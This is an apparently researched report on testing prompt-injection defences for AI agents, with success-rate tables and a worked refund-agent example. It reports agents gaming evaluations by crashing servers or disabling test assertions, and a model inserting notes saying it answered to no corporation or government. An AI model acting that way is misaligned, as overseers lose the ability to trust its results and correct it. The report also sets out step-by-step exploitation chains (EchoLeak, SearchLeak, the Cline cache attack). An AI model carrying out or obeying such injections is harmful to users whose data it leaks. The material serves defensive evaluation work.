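Testing with even a strong automated attack can miss attacks that people find. In 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people as a group, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

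### A cheaper attacker

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to learn whether anyone could break these defences, not how hard it would be. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) calls an attacker with full knowledge of the defence "largely theoretical" and asks when a realistic attacker would be enough to break it. That was the June version of a paper now called *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The current version tests ten defences and five main models on six sets of tasks, three from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

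AutoDojo's attacker can put text where an agent will read it, but doesn't know the user's request or which defence is active. The attacker learns only how many attacks succeeded, which a thief could find out by counting incoming payments. The attack starts from a ranked list of known injections. A language model uses the list to propose reasons why some injections did better, then writes a new one. AutoDojo tests the new injection on the user requests that would lead an agent to read it, adds its score to the list, and repeats the process. It stops after six rounds, though each round can involve many runs of the agent.

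The table gives attack success rates on the AgentDojo tasks, first for the built-in attack and then for AutoDojo's new ones.

| Defence | What it does | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6%, then 52.4% | 6.9%, then 8.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool result | 39.3%, then 40.4% | 0.8%, then 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool results | 51.7%, then 46.8% | 3.1%, then 5.4% |
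| PromptGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 54.2%, then 49.4% | 3.6%, then 5.1% |
| PIGuard | The same | 0.0%, then 28.0% | 0.0%, then 5.1% |
| Protect AI | The same | 7.2%, then 15.4% | 3.1%, then 2.8% |
| DataFilter | Has a language model remove injections | 12.6%, then 33.4% | 0.8%, then 4.6% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy written for the task | 8.2%, then 7.7% | 1.8%, then 1.5% |
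| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a planned sequence | 2.6%, then 6.4% | 0.3%, then 1.0% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading untrusted data | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 1.8%, then 1.8% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 6.4%, then 4.4% | 0.5%, then 1.8% |

Some of the second figures are lower because AutoDojo must return a new injection even when an old one works better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher figure in each cell is the better guide. Ma and colleagues ran the evaluation once and reported no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two mean little.

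PIGuard stopped every built-in attack on all five models, but new attacks got through on all of them, at rates from 0.8% to 28.0%. The difference between built-in and new attacks is much too large to be chance. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had altered to list a new account for payment. No sentence in the bill looked like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

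Success against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini rose only from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. When Ma and colleagues told the attacker why each attempt had failed and what scores PIGuard had given, success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker got past the filter more often, but its texts persuaded the agent less often. Nasr and colleagues also passed on PIGuard's scores, and their search succeeded 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. They used different models and a different selection of tasks, so their larger budget can't explain the whole gap.

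#### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user requests by how much they left to outside text. Some requests, such as changing an address to one the user types, specify everything. Others, such as paying a bill, name the action but leave the details to a document. The vaguest, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, leave even the action to outside text.

With GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests, 31.1% with missing details, and 54.2% with the vaguest requests. Without any defence, the built-in attack also succeeded more often as requests became vaguer, at 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%. When the user has told the agent to do whatever a page lists, the attacker only has to add an item to the list, which gives a filter that looks for suspicious commands little to detect.

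The vaguest group of requests on AgentDojo has only four, which make 24 cases. AgentDyn has twelve such requests, and the same pattern appeared in two of its three task sets. In the third, agents made similar tool calls regardless of the request, and vagueness made no consistent difference.

The refund agent's instruction is closer to the vague end, because the shop has told it to deal with whatever customers write. If testers replaced that instruction with "refund order 88240", their tests would probably overstate the agent's safety. The result also supports using a CaMeL-style plan, in which the model that reads the ticket reports only whether the item is broken.

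### What known attacks are still good for

Fixed test suites are useful even if passing them proves little, because a failure is strong evidence of a problem. If April's model falls for a ticket that March's model resisted, a few runs are enough for the shop to find the regression.

Known attacks also ranked undefended models much as new attacks did in two sets of tests. AgentDojo's built-in attack put AutoDojo's five models in the same order as the new attacks did. It also ranked the four models in Nasr and colleagues' search tests correctly, apart from a tie at 100%. Models differed widely in the Gray Swan competition too, where people wrote the attacks, so the differences between models are not an artefact of automated attacks. But a known attack that ranks models correctly can still greatly underestimate how often a new attack will succeed. The built-in attack never succeeded against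 undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides an even clearer example, in which two models that a buyer might have thought fairly similar differed widely once the attack was improved. AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded in 10.4% of cases against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. After up to 601 attempts per case at improving the same attack, the rates were 68.2% and 6.2%. The Haiku figures come from a sample of 97 cases, so the increase was from four successes to six.

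Haiku's low score against the known attack therefore did predict a low score against new ones, at least from these attackers. The same Qwen model wrote the attacks, which might explain why they failed to break a stronger model. However, Climbing the Hill, a rival attacker trained against paid frontier models, also succeeded in only 5.2% of cases.

A suite of known attacks can stop predicting resistance to new ones once developers train on it. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers added automatically generated attacks, most of them variations on two templates, to a model's training data. Attacks from a family the model hadn't seen then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The shop should keep some of its hostile tickets away from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions and filters.

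### How many attempts a real attacker gets

The strongest objection to adaptive testing is that real attackers rarely have hundreds of attempts and a full view of the agent's tool calls. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback is much weaker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's answers and changes its approach between rounds. The attacking model succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when they counted only its first turn.

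Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their test favors the attacker. An outsider seldom knows the details of the agent, and each failed attempt risks detection. They say their success rates are neither an estimate of the risk in real use nor an upper limit on it. The shop therefore can't predict how many attacks will succeed by multiplying a 68% success rate from such a test by the number of tickets it receives.

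Limiting an attacker's attempts may still give little protection. When Nasr and colleagues' search attack broke Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on which of seven defences was in place. A busy support desk might not notice 46 strange tickets. An attacker can also build a similar agent on the same public model, practise on it in private, and send the shop only the attack that works. The attacker would have to guess the shop's instructions to its agent, but CAISI's new attacks worked on tasks they had not been tuned for.

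### Defences that held

AutoDojo had the least success against defences that limit what the agent can do. CaMeL kept the attack success rate between 0.0% and 1.8% on all five models. All its failures were in the travel tests, possibly because the attacker's goals there include the hotel recommendation that FIDES also failed to stop. ROPE let 4.4% of attacks succeed with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo and 2.9% on AgentDyn. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move towards such defences.

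Progent and DRIFT also enforce limits in code, but both consult a language model while the agent runs. AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on every model, although the rate never exceeded 9.0% on AgentDojo. Against Progent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the success rate averaged 4.6%, but attacks on the vaguest requests succeeded in 5 of 24 cases.

These results show resistance to a weak attacker, limited to six rounds. Four of the people who wrote AutoDojo also built ROPE. Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers were much stronger, left out CaMeL and similar designs because in most of their scenarios the agent would have fixed its plan before reading the attacker's text, and the attack would have been certain to fail. They suggest testing such designs on tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. CaMeL's low attack success rates are also partly due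 to inactivity, since with GPT-4o-mini it completed only 26.3% of user tasks when nobody was attacking.

### What a test report has to state

Attacks on PIGuard could succeed 0%, 28% or 71% of the time, depending on the attacker and the model. A report that gives the success rate without describing the attacker is therefore almost useless to a buyer.

A report should describe the attacker's access both while developing the attack and while carrying it out. Kim and colleagues classify attackers only by their access during the attack, but someone who can only file a ticket may have spent a month practising on a copy of the agent. Knowledge of the defence can matter too. The search attack on MELON with Llama 3.3 succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

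The number of attempts is also not enough to describe a budget. Damianakis and Psounis found that, with training included, one attempt with the attack tool PIMiner used about 24 times as much computing as one with AutoPI. Reports should give the cost, including any training or preparation, and the success rate at several levels of spending. If the rate was still rising when the budget ran out, the final figure is only a lower bound.

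A report that describes its attacks as "adaptive" should also say what the attackers changed in response to the defence and which kinds of attack they tried. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke 13 image-classifier defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but resisted an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

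For the refund agent, the description might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge during development | Model, four tools and type of filter, but not the developer's instructions |
| Access during the attack | Ticket form only |
| Feedback | The agent's emailed reply |
| Budget | Two experienced testers for three days, and $400 of model calls |
| Attempts | Up to 200 tickets for each attacker goal |
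| Tuning | Testers revised each ticket after it failed against the current filter |
| Techniques | False authority, fake system messages, altered invoices and foreign languages |
| Result | Success for each goal after 1, 10, 50 and 200 tickets, with confidence bounds |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, instructions, filter and tools, and the share of honest customers served correctly |

### A prediction that could be checked

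Researchers could settle much of this dispute by making predictions and testing them. They would score several dozen agents on a public collection of known attacks, publish the results, and make no further changes to the agents. Independent attackers would then write new attacks under three conditions: one blind attempt, fifty attempts with only outwardly visible results, and several months with full knowledge of the design. Some agents should come from developers who had trained them on the public collection, and others from developers who had never seen it.

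If the old scores predicted success rates at the two smaller budgets, a shop could reasonably use them to choose a model. If they predicted those rates only for agents that had never trained on the collection, evaluators would have to keep their attacks secret and replace them often. Companies could help show which budget matters most by publishing how many attempts real attackers made and what they appeared to know. Evaluators should also use the largest budget to attack CaMeL and ROPE on tasks where the agent can't plan every step in advance, because nobody has yet reported a test that strong.

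## What counts as a failure, and when it is a vulnerability

To report an attack success rate, testers need a rule for which runs count as successes. For ordinary software, they take that rule from a specification. The refund agent's specification is only a loose request to refund the customer if the complaint is justified. A €40 refund on order 88240 is right only if the kettle broke, but the ledger looks the same whether or not it did.

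Testers using the sealed copy know whose kettle broke because they invented the customers, but the agent doesn't have that information. If an invented customer lies convincingly, the refund would cost the shop €40 but doesn't show that the agent malfunctioned. A fairer test gives the agent access to evidence of the lie, such as a delivery record showing that the customer sent the parcel back unopened. If the agent still refunds the customer for a broken kettle, it has made a mistake.

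Testers also have to decide whose intentions count. In June 2026, Willison relayed reports that hackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The bot did what the hackers asked, so a test that compared the result with the request would have passed. To catch the failure, testers need a separate rule that an account's email address can change only with its owner's consent.

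### Five oracles and their errors

| Oracle | Check on the refund agent | Possible false positive | Possible false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effect at a sink | Mail goes to an address other than the customer's | Staff approved a courier's address yesterday | Data leaves through the parcel-number field |
| Changed database state | A refund exceeds the price paid | A member of staff added a goodwill payment during the run | The agent reads and leaks records without changing them |
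| Planted secret | An invented customer's address appears in outgoing data | The agent confirms that customer's own address to them | The agent encodes the address first |
| Rule over the trace | The agent queries an order that isn't on the ticket | The complaint covers two orders | An image in the email leaks data after the last tool call |
| Second model as judge | A model reads the trace and decides whether the agent did its job | The request is unusual but legitimate | The attacker's pretext convinces the judge too |

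Checks on effects are the easiest to trust. Wu and colleagues explain that ChainFuzzer confirms its findings with a separate check for each kind of sink. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an injection that made an agent book a trip for $0. Comparing the booking with the price list would have exposed it. The researchers also got credit card details out of the agent, which a database check alone could miss.

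The effect a test checks for can also have the wrong cause. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records for successes that agents had earned improperly. On one internal benchmark, agents had to exploit known vulnerabilities. In at least 4.8% of its records, the agent crashed the server instead, and the automatic check counted the crash as a success. In at least 0.2% of the records from a coding benchmark, agents passed tests by disabling the assertions.

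Finding a planted secret outside the system is clear evidence of a leak, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked. Microsoft (2025) points out that an attacker can encode data in the address of an image, or leak a single bit by controlling whether the agent calls a tool. Testers can search for common encodings as well as the plain text, but no text search will detect a bit leaked through the agent's choice to call a tool.

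Rules that check the trace catch odd behaviour even when it does no damage. Willison describes an OpenAI report about a model that was updating web software during training. When the model summarised its progress to free up space, it added instructions telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. It carried on working, and OpenAI saw no effect on its behaviour in that run. A rule against new instructions in an agent's notes would fail this run, even though a check on effects would pass it. The shop would be wise to fail a run like this, because its refund agent reuses its notes on later tickets.

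#### How much a judge's errors matter

A second model can judge intent better than fixed rules can, but its errors are harder to measure. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews a coding agent's actions. Anthropic's 89% figure for this mode covers only clearly dangerous commands and doesn't show how often the reviewer blocks harmless ones. Rehberger saw this error in a few runs of his attack on auto mode, when the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it but the reviewer blocked its command.

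When successful attacks are rare, false alarms distort the results more than misses do. Let p be the true attack success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and f the share of other runs that it flags by mistake. The judge will report a rate of

ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose p is 0.2%, s is 89% and f is 1%. In 10,000 runs, the judge flags 18 of the 20 successful attacks and about 100 harmless runs. The reported rate is 1.2%, six times the true rate. Testers who know s and f can recover p by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by s − f. But if they believe f is 1.1% when it is 1%, they will estimate p at about 0.09%, less than half its true value. So a judge is useful for choosing which traces a person should read, but unreliable for measuring a rate this low.

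### Why the final reply misleads

The agent's reply on ticket 4128 showed no sign of the theft, because the stolen records went out in a different email. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition also often kept signs of their attacks out of the agent's reply.

The reply can also make a safe run look like a failure. A well-behaved agent might quote the "audit" paragraph and explain why it ignored it, and a search for "customer list" would flag that run. Testers should still check the reply for harm, because it can contain another customer's address or a recommendation that an attacker planted.

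### EchoLeak

The same difficulties arise outside the test lab. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

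1. The attacker sends a long email that resembles a staff handbook. It repeats the same instructions under headings such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot is likely to retrieve part of it for many different questions.
2. The instructions seem to address the employee and never mention AI. Microsoft's injection classifier lets them through.
3. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and the instructions tell it to put the most sensitive information it can find into a web address.
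4. Copilot's filter removes outside links from answers, but it misses a notation that puts the address on a separate line. The same notation works for images.
5. The browser loads images automatically, but only from approved domains. The attacker therefore uses a Microsoft Teams address that fetches any other address passed to it. Teams forwards the request to the attacker's server, with the stolen data inside.

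The email also told its reader never to mention it, "for compliance reasons", so Copilot's answer didn't name its source. The victim would have seen what looked like a broken image, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). A trace of Copilot's tool calls wouldn't have shown the theft either, because the browser sent the data.

Microsoft told the journalist Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that it had fixed the problem before it affected customers, who did not need to do anything. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told her that the fix took five months, which he considered very slow. He said Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. He blamed a basic design flaw in agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from describing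 the problem as general, but the confused deputy argument supports Gruss's view.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but no one is known to have used it on a customer. The public vulnerability record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists no exploitation.

### SearchLeak, a year later

*SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by another security company, Varonis, describes a second chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contains a search query, which Copilot treats as instructions to find an email and put its title into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turns any such image into harmless text, but only after Copilot has finished writing, and by then the browser has already requested the image. The request goes to Bing, which is an approved domain. Bing's image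 search then fetches the attacker's address and passes on the title.

The instructions replaced the spaces in the title with underscores, so testers who planted a secret title and searched outgoing traffic for its exact text would have missed the leak.

### Reproducing an attack that works only sometimes

A supplier that receives a report first tries to reproduce the attack. OpenAI pays for reports of third-party injection only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. This rule saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but an attack that works less often can still be dangerous. An attack on the refund agent that works one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who sent 22 tickets would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

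Reviewers can also reject a valid report by chance. If an exploit has a 50% chance of working on each attempt, reviewers who try it ten times will see fewer than five successes 38% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, along with the traces and dates.

The dates of the report and the review matter because a hosted product can change between them. In a post about manipulated AI recommendations, Microsoft writes that several previously reported behaviours "could no longer be reproduced". Microsoft's fixes may be the reason, but outsiders could not distinguish their effect from that of an unannounced model change or a run of failed attempts.

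Suppliers can avoid some of this uncertainty by replaying the model's output without running the model, as the shop can with its recorded tool calls. An engineer can give EchoLeak's image address to the link filter and get the same result every time. To reproduce the SearchLeak flaw, the engineer has to feed in Copilot's answer gradually, as it arrives in use, because the safeguard works when it receives the whole answer at once.

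### Scoring severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a short list of judgements, such as whether the attacker needs a login, into a score from 0 to 10. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave different scores to both the EchoLeak and SearchLeak flaws. The EchoLeak scores are in the public record, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* gives those for SearchLeak.

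| Flaw | Microsoft | NVD | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 9.3 | 7.5 | Whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, and whether the attacker can alter data |
| SearchLeak | 6.5 | 7.5 | Whether the victim has to do anything |

The first disagreement stems from the confused deputy problem. An email that makes Copilot leak the mailbox it reads crosses a boundary only if Copilot and the mailbox have separate authority, rather than counting as one component. Under the CVSS formula, treating them as separate would raise NVD's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to 8.6 with no other change. On SearchLeak, Microsoft's judgement is more accurate, because the victim has to click a link. Microsoft still marked the flaw "critical" on its own scale, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026).

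CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest is "attack complexity", which is either low or high, and both scorers rated EchoLeak's as low. An injection that works 5% of the time could easily get the same score as one that works 95% of the time. The shop would do better to record the worst effect and the measured success rate separately.

The flaw is also awkward to classify. An early copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists EchoLeak as command injection. The current record uses a broader category for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in text. That category fits the link filter, which missed a piece of notation, but it fits the model poorly because the email's instructions contained no special elements to neutralise.

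### Assigning fault

The EchoLeak record lists one affected product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, although the attack also needed an OpenAI model to follow the email's instructions and a Teams service to forward the data. Naming only Copilot caused little trouble because Microsoft ran nearly every part and could repair them all.

An attack in early 2026 on Cline, a coding agent, involved more companies. Willison describes how Cline used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and Cline had allowed Claude Code to run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that a bug report's title could make Claude Code install a hostile package. The sorting job held no release passwords, but it shared a cache of saved files with the job that published new versions. The package could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the old files, then add malicious files for the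 publishing job to load. Cline was slow to act on Khan's warning, and an unknown attacker published a tampered version of Cline's software.

Anthropic could have made the model less likely to obey the title, and GitHub could have separated the caches. Cline could have broken the chain for certain by taking away the agent's command line or giving the publishing job its own cache, so it seems fair to put most of the fault on Cline. Blaming whoever had a reliable fix does favour model suppliers, who rarely have one. A supplier should share the blame if its default settings led many customers into the same mistake, but Cline had picked the agent's tools itself.

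### Checking that a fix worked

Customers can do little to verify a repair to a hosted service, because they get no patch to examine and no old version to compare with the new one. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a notice about another flaw, says that Microsoft has already dealt with the flaw and that customers don't need to take any action.

The supplier can at least rerun the exploit. If it used to work half the time, five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time if nothing had changed. If it used to work one time in ten, the supplier needs 29 straight failures to be about as sure. Either result shows that the success rate has fallen, but it could still be well above zero.

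Blocking variants of an attack is harder than blocking the reported attack. Microsoft says it looks beyond each reported issue and protects against the general class, but SearchLeak suggests that it didn't fully manage this after EchoLeak. The two attacks had different entry points and filter failures, yet both ended with an image request to an approved Microsoft domain that would fetch an outside address. SearchLeak used Bing, which was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. That list was the obvious place to look for variants. A thorough check of the EchoLeak repair would have tried to make each domain on it fetch a test address, though this might not have exposed Bing's image search in 2025.

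More flaws have followed. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, describes another theft through a crafted link. Microsoft patched the flaw in August. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy found a way to hide instructions in a Word document so that Copilot copies them into new documents, which can spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication but had no fix for the whole class of attack.

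### Defect or limitation

Under Microsoft's published rule, prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability", but it becomes one when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or actions the user didn't intend. Microsoft sensibly reasons that people put text into a model's input to influence the output. It calls injection an inherent risk of current models, and elsewhere advises customers to assume that injection is inevitable and design their systems to contain it.

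OpenAI pays for some injection reports without deciding whether they describe vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme covering these reports accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI's teams can move a report to its ordinary security programme.

These rules keep trivial results out of the queue. If a ticket makes the refund agent end its email with a silly greeting, the shop has learned something about the model but has no vulnerability to fix. A supplier that called every such result a vulnerability would have thousands of open reports that it could not close.

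Researchers answer that "limitation" can become an excuse. The vendor TecnetOne recounts that the engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, and Microsoft replied that they didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. Aim's researchers would say that a company that connects a manipulable model to private mail has made a design decision and should answer for it. Ravia compares Copilot to a program that runs with high privileges on behalf of a less privileged one, and operating system makers can't dismiss misuse of such programs as a limitation.

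Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides separate the model from the product. Models sometimes obey a stranger's instructions, which is a limitation for now. But it is a defect in the product if the stranger's text can make it send out the contents of a user's mailbox, and suppliers usually treat it as one when a researcher demonstrates the whole chain. Anthropic refused a bounty for the attack that spelled out a user's name link by link, saying it had already found the flaw internally, but it removed the permission that made the attack possible.

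The impact rule works less well when no data leaks and no permission fails. Microsoft's post on manipulated recommendations describes a hypothetical company that signs a contract worth millions after its finance chief's assistant praises a supplier because of something planted weeks earlier. The assistant only gave bad advice. The rule can also lead to different ratings for the same model in different products. An injection that only changes the wording of a chatbot's answer could empty a shop's customer table if the shop built its agent on the same model. If the model supplier closes the report as harmless, it may never tell the shop.

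### A coding agent that obeyed nobody

Rehberger's August 2026 attack on auto mode doesn't fit comfortably within either side's definition. The hostile file in the archive has the same name as Python's standard struct module, so Python runs the file when the agent's code loads another module that needs struct. Prompted by a reader, Willison later renamed it a "confused environment attack", because the agent had not followed a malicious instruction.

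This run passes if testers define failure as obeying an untrusted instruction, but a check for programs started from downloaded files would catch it. Microsoft's impact rule would presumably cover it, since the attacker's code runs with the user's permissions. It is less clear whether OpenAI's bounty rule would, because that rule refers to attacker text that hijacks an agent, and the text here did not hijack the agent in the usual sense. The success rate that Rehberger claims would easily satisfy the rule's reproducibility requirement.

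Assigning fault is just as hard. Python loaded the file as designed, and a careful human programmer might have made the same mistake. Rehberger advises running such agents in a sealed environment with restricted network access and no access to passwords, which would limit the damage however the flaw is classified.

### What rejected reports could show

Suppliers already hold much of the evidence needed to judge whether their rules are too narrow. They could publish the injection reports they rejected, with the reasons, and let outsiders check two years later how many of those injections had become part of a working attack. If hardly any had, the impact rule would be a reasonable way to ration effort, but if many had, suppliers should start treating a reliable injection as a defect before anyone finds the other steps needed for an attack.

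A second experiment could test the oracles on several hundred recorded runs in which researchers know the facts and what the attacker planted. They would apply all five checks to each run and count the errors each check makes. They could also give the runs to suppliers' review teams, independent researchers and companies that use agents, and ask each group which runs were failures. If the groups disagreed about runs in which data leaked, they would need a common severity rule. If they disagreed mostly about cases like the €40 refund, better oracles wouldn't help much, and the shop would first have to write down what it means by a justified complaint.

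## How much useful work enforced limits leave possible

The shop could make its refund agent very safe by blocking every refund that depends on something a customer wrote, but then the agent would never refund anyone. People who want to focus testing on deterministic controls assume that ordinary code can enforce tight limits while the agent still does nearly all its work. If they are wrong, companies will loosen the limits to get the work done. The model's judgement would then have to provide part of the security, so testers would have to measure it.

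Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security. How much work a company gives up for a given level of security depends on the design, the model and the kind of work.

### What FIDES gives up

The most detailed figures are for FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planner and checks labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. With the checks on, they found no successful attack that broke the policies. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

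| Environment | Basic agent, no checks, GPT-4o | Basic agent with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, o1 | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% | 95% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% | 90% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 56% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 57% |

Over all 97 tasks, the basic agent without checks completed about 82% with GPT-4o, while FIDES with checks completed about 52%. With o1, the figures were 81% and 62%, respectively.

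A task is data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Posting a summary of three emails is data independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary without the planner reading the emails. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request is not, because the right tool calls depend on the emails' contents. Under the policies in this test, a perfect model should finish all the data-independent tasks but could finish only some of the others.

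In the banking and Slack environments, FIDES with o1 completed almost as many tasks as there are data-independent ones, so a better model would complete few more unless the policies changed. In the other two environments, it fell more than 20 percentage points short of the data-independent share, so a better model could help a good deal. With GPT-4o, some failures were plain mistakes, such as confusing variable names. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

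Some of the successes were lucky. In one task, the agent is supposed to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner treated a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description.

### Reruns and rival designs

The share of tasks completed by CaMeL, which writes its plan before it reads untrusted data, varies widely between tests. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports 77%. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, switching on its policy checks halved the share it completed. In the AutoDojo tests, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, it completed 26.3%.

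The choice of model probably explains part of the spread, because CaMeL's planner has to write a working program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest, one-time job. That would be true for the shop's own tools, but a courier company could change its tracking tool's output at any time, and the description would then need updating.

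Less restrictive rules can preserve more work. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE and used it to compare two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The other, a provenance policy, checks each action separately to see whether the user asked for its effect and where details such as the recipient came from. All the agents in this comparison also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

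| Policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The comparison is unfair to FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's built-in agent, without the planner that hides untrusted text. Costa and colleagues' basic agent with checks did about as badly. The built-in agent still completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the FIDES policy, with a similar attack success rate. But the attacks were AgentDojo's fixed ones, and an adaptive attacker might find a larger difference in attack success.

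Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments, seems to prevent even less useful work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites an evaluation in which Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed more of its users' tasks with Progent (61.3%) than without it (54.0%), presumably because attackers diverted it less often.

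Enforcement can also help an agent that nobody is attacking. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can then try a permitted action. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose by 31.1 percentage points. These results are encouraging for the refund agent, which does similar work, but the experiment tested whether agents follow business rules, not whether they resist injected text.

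### Tokens, delays and workarounds

In the airline tests, FORGE's check typically took under a millisecond, and runs took less than 7% longer on average. Designs that split the work between several models are slower and cost more because they call models more often. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed. Its planner sends queries to the quarantined model one at a time and makes one tool call at a time.

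Enforcing limits can be very expensive on long tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer. Model calls cost $5.40 in total for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES, which is about $4.50 a task for FIDES. The undefended agent read 1.8 million tokens, CaMeL 3.0 million and FIDES 51.7 million. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may exaggerate the difference. CaMeL's planner also had to write long plans to allow for everything that might appear on the screen. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) left CaMeL out of its larger benchmark because running it there would have been impractical.

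Simple restrictions also raise costs when they rule out the usual way of doing a job. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under enforced security policies. Under the strictest policy, average cost rose to 2.59 times the normal level on tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, and to 1.14 times on tasks whose standard solution still worked. Testers can tell which group a task belongs to by running its standard solution under the policy before paying for any agent runs.

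### Jobs that rules handle badly

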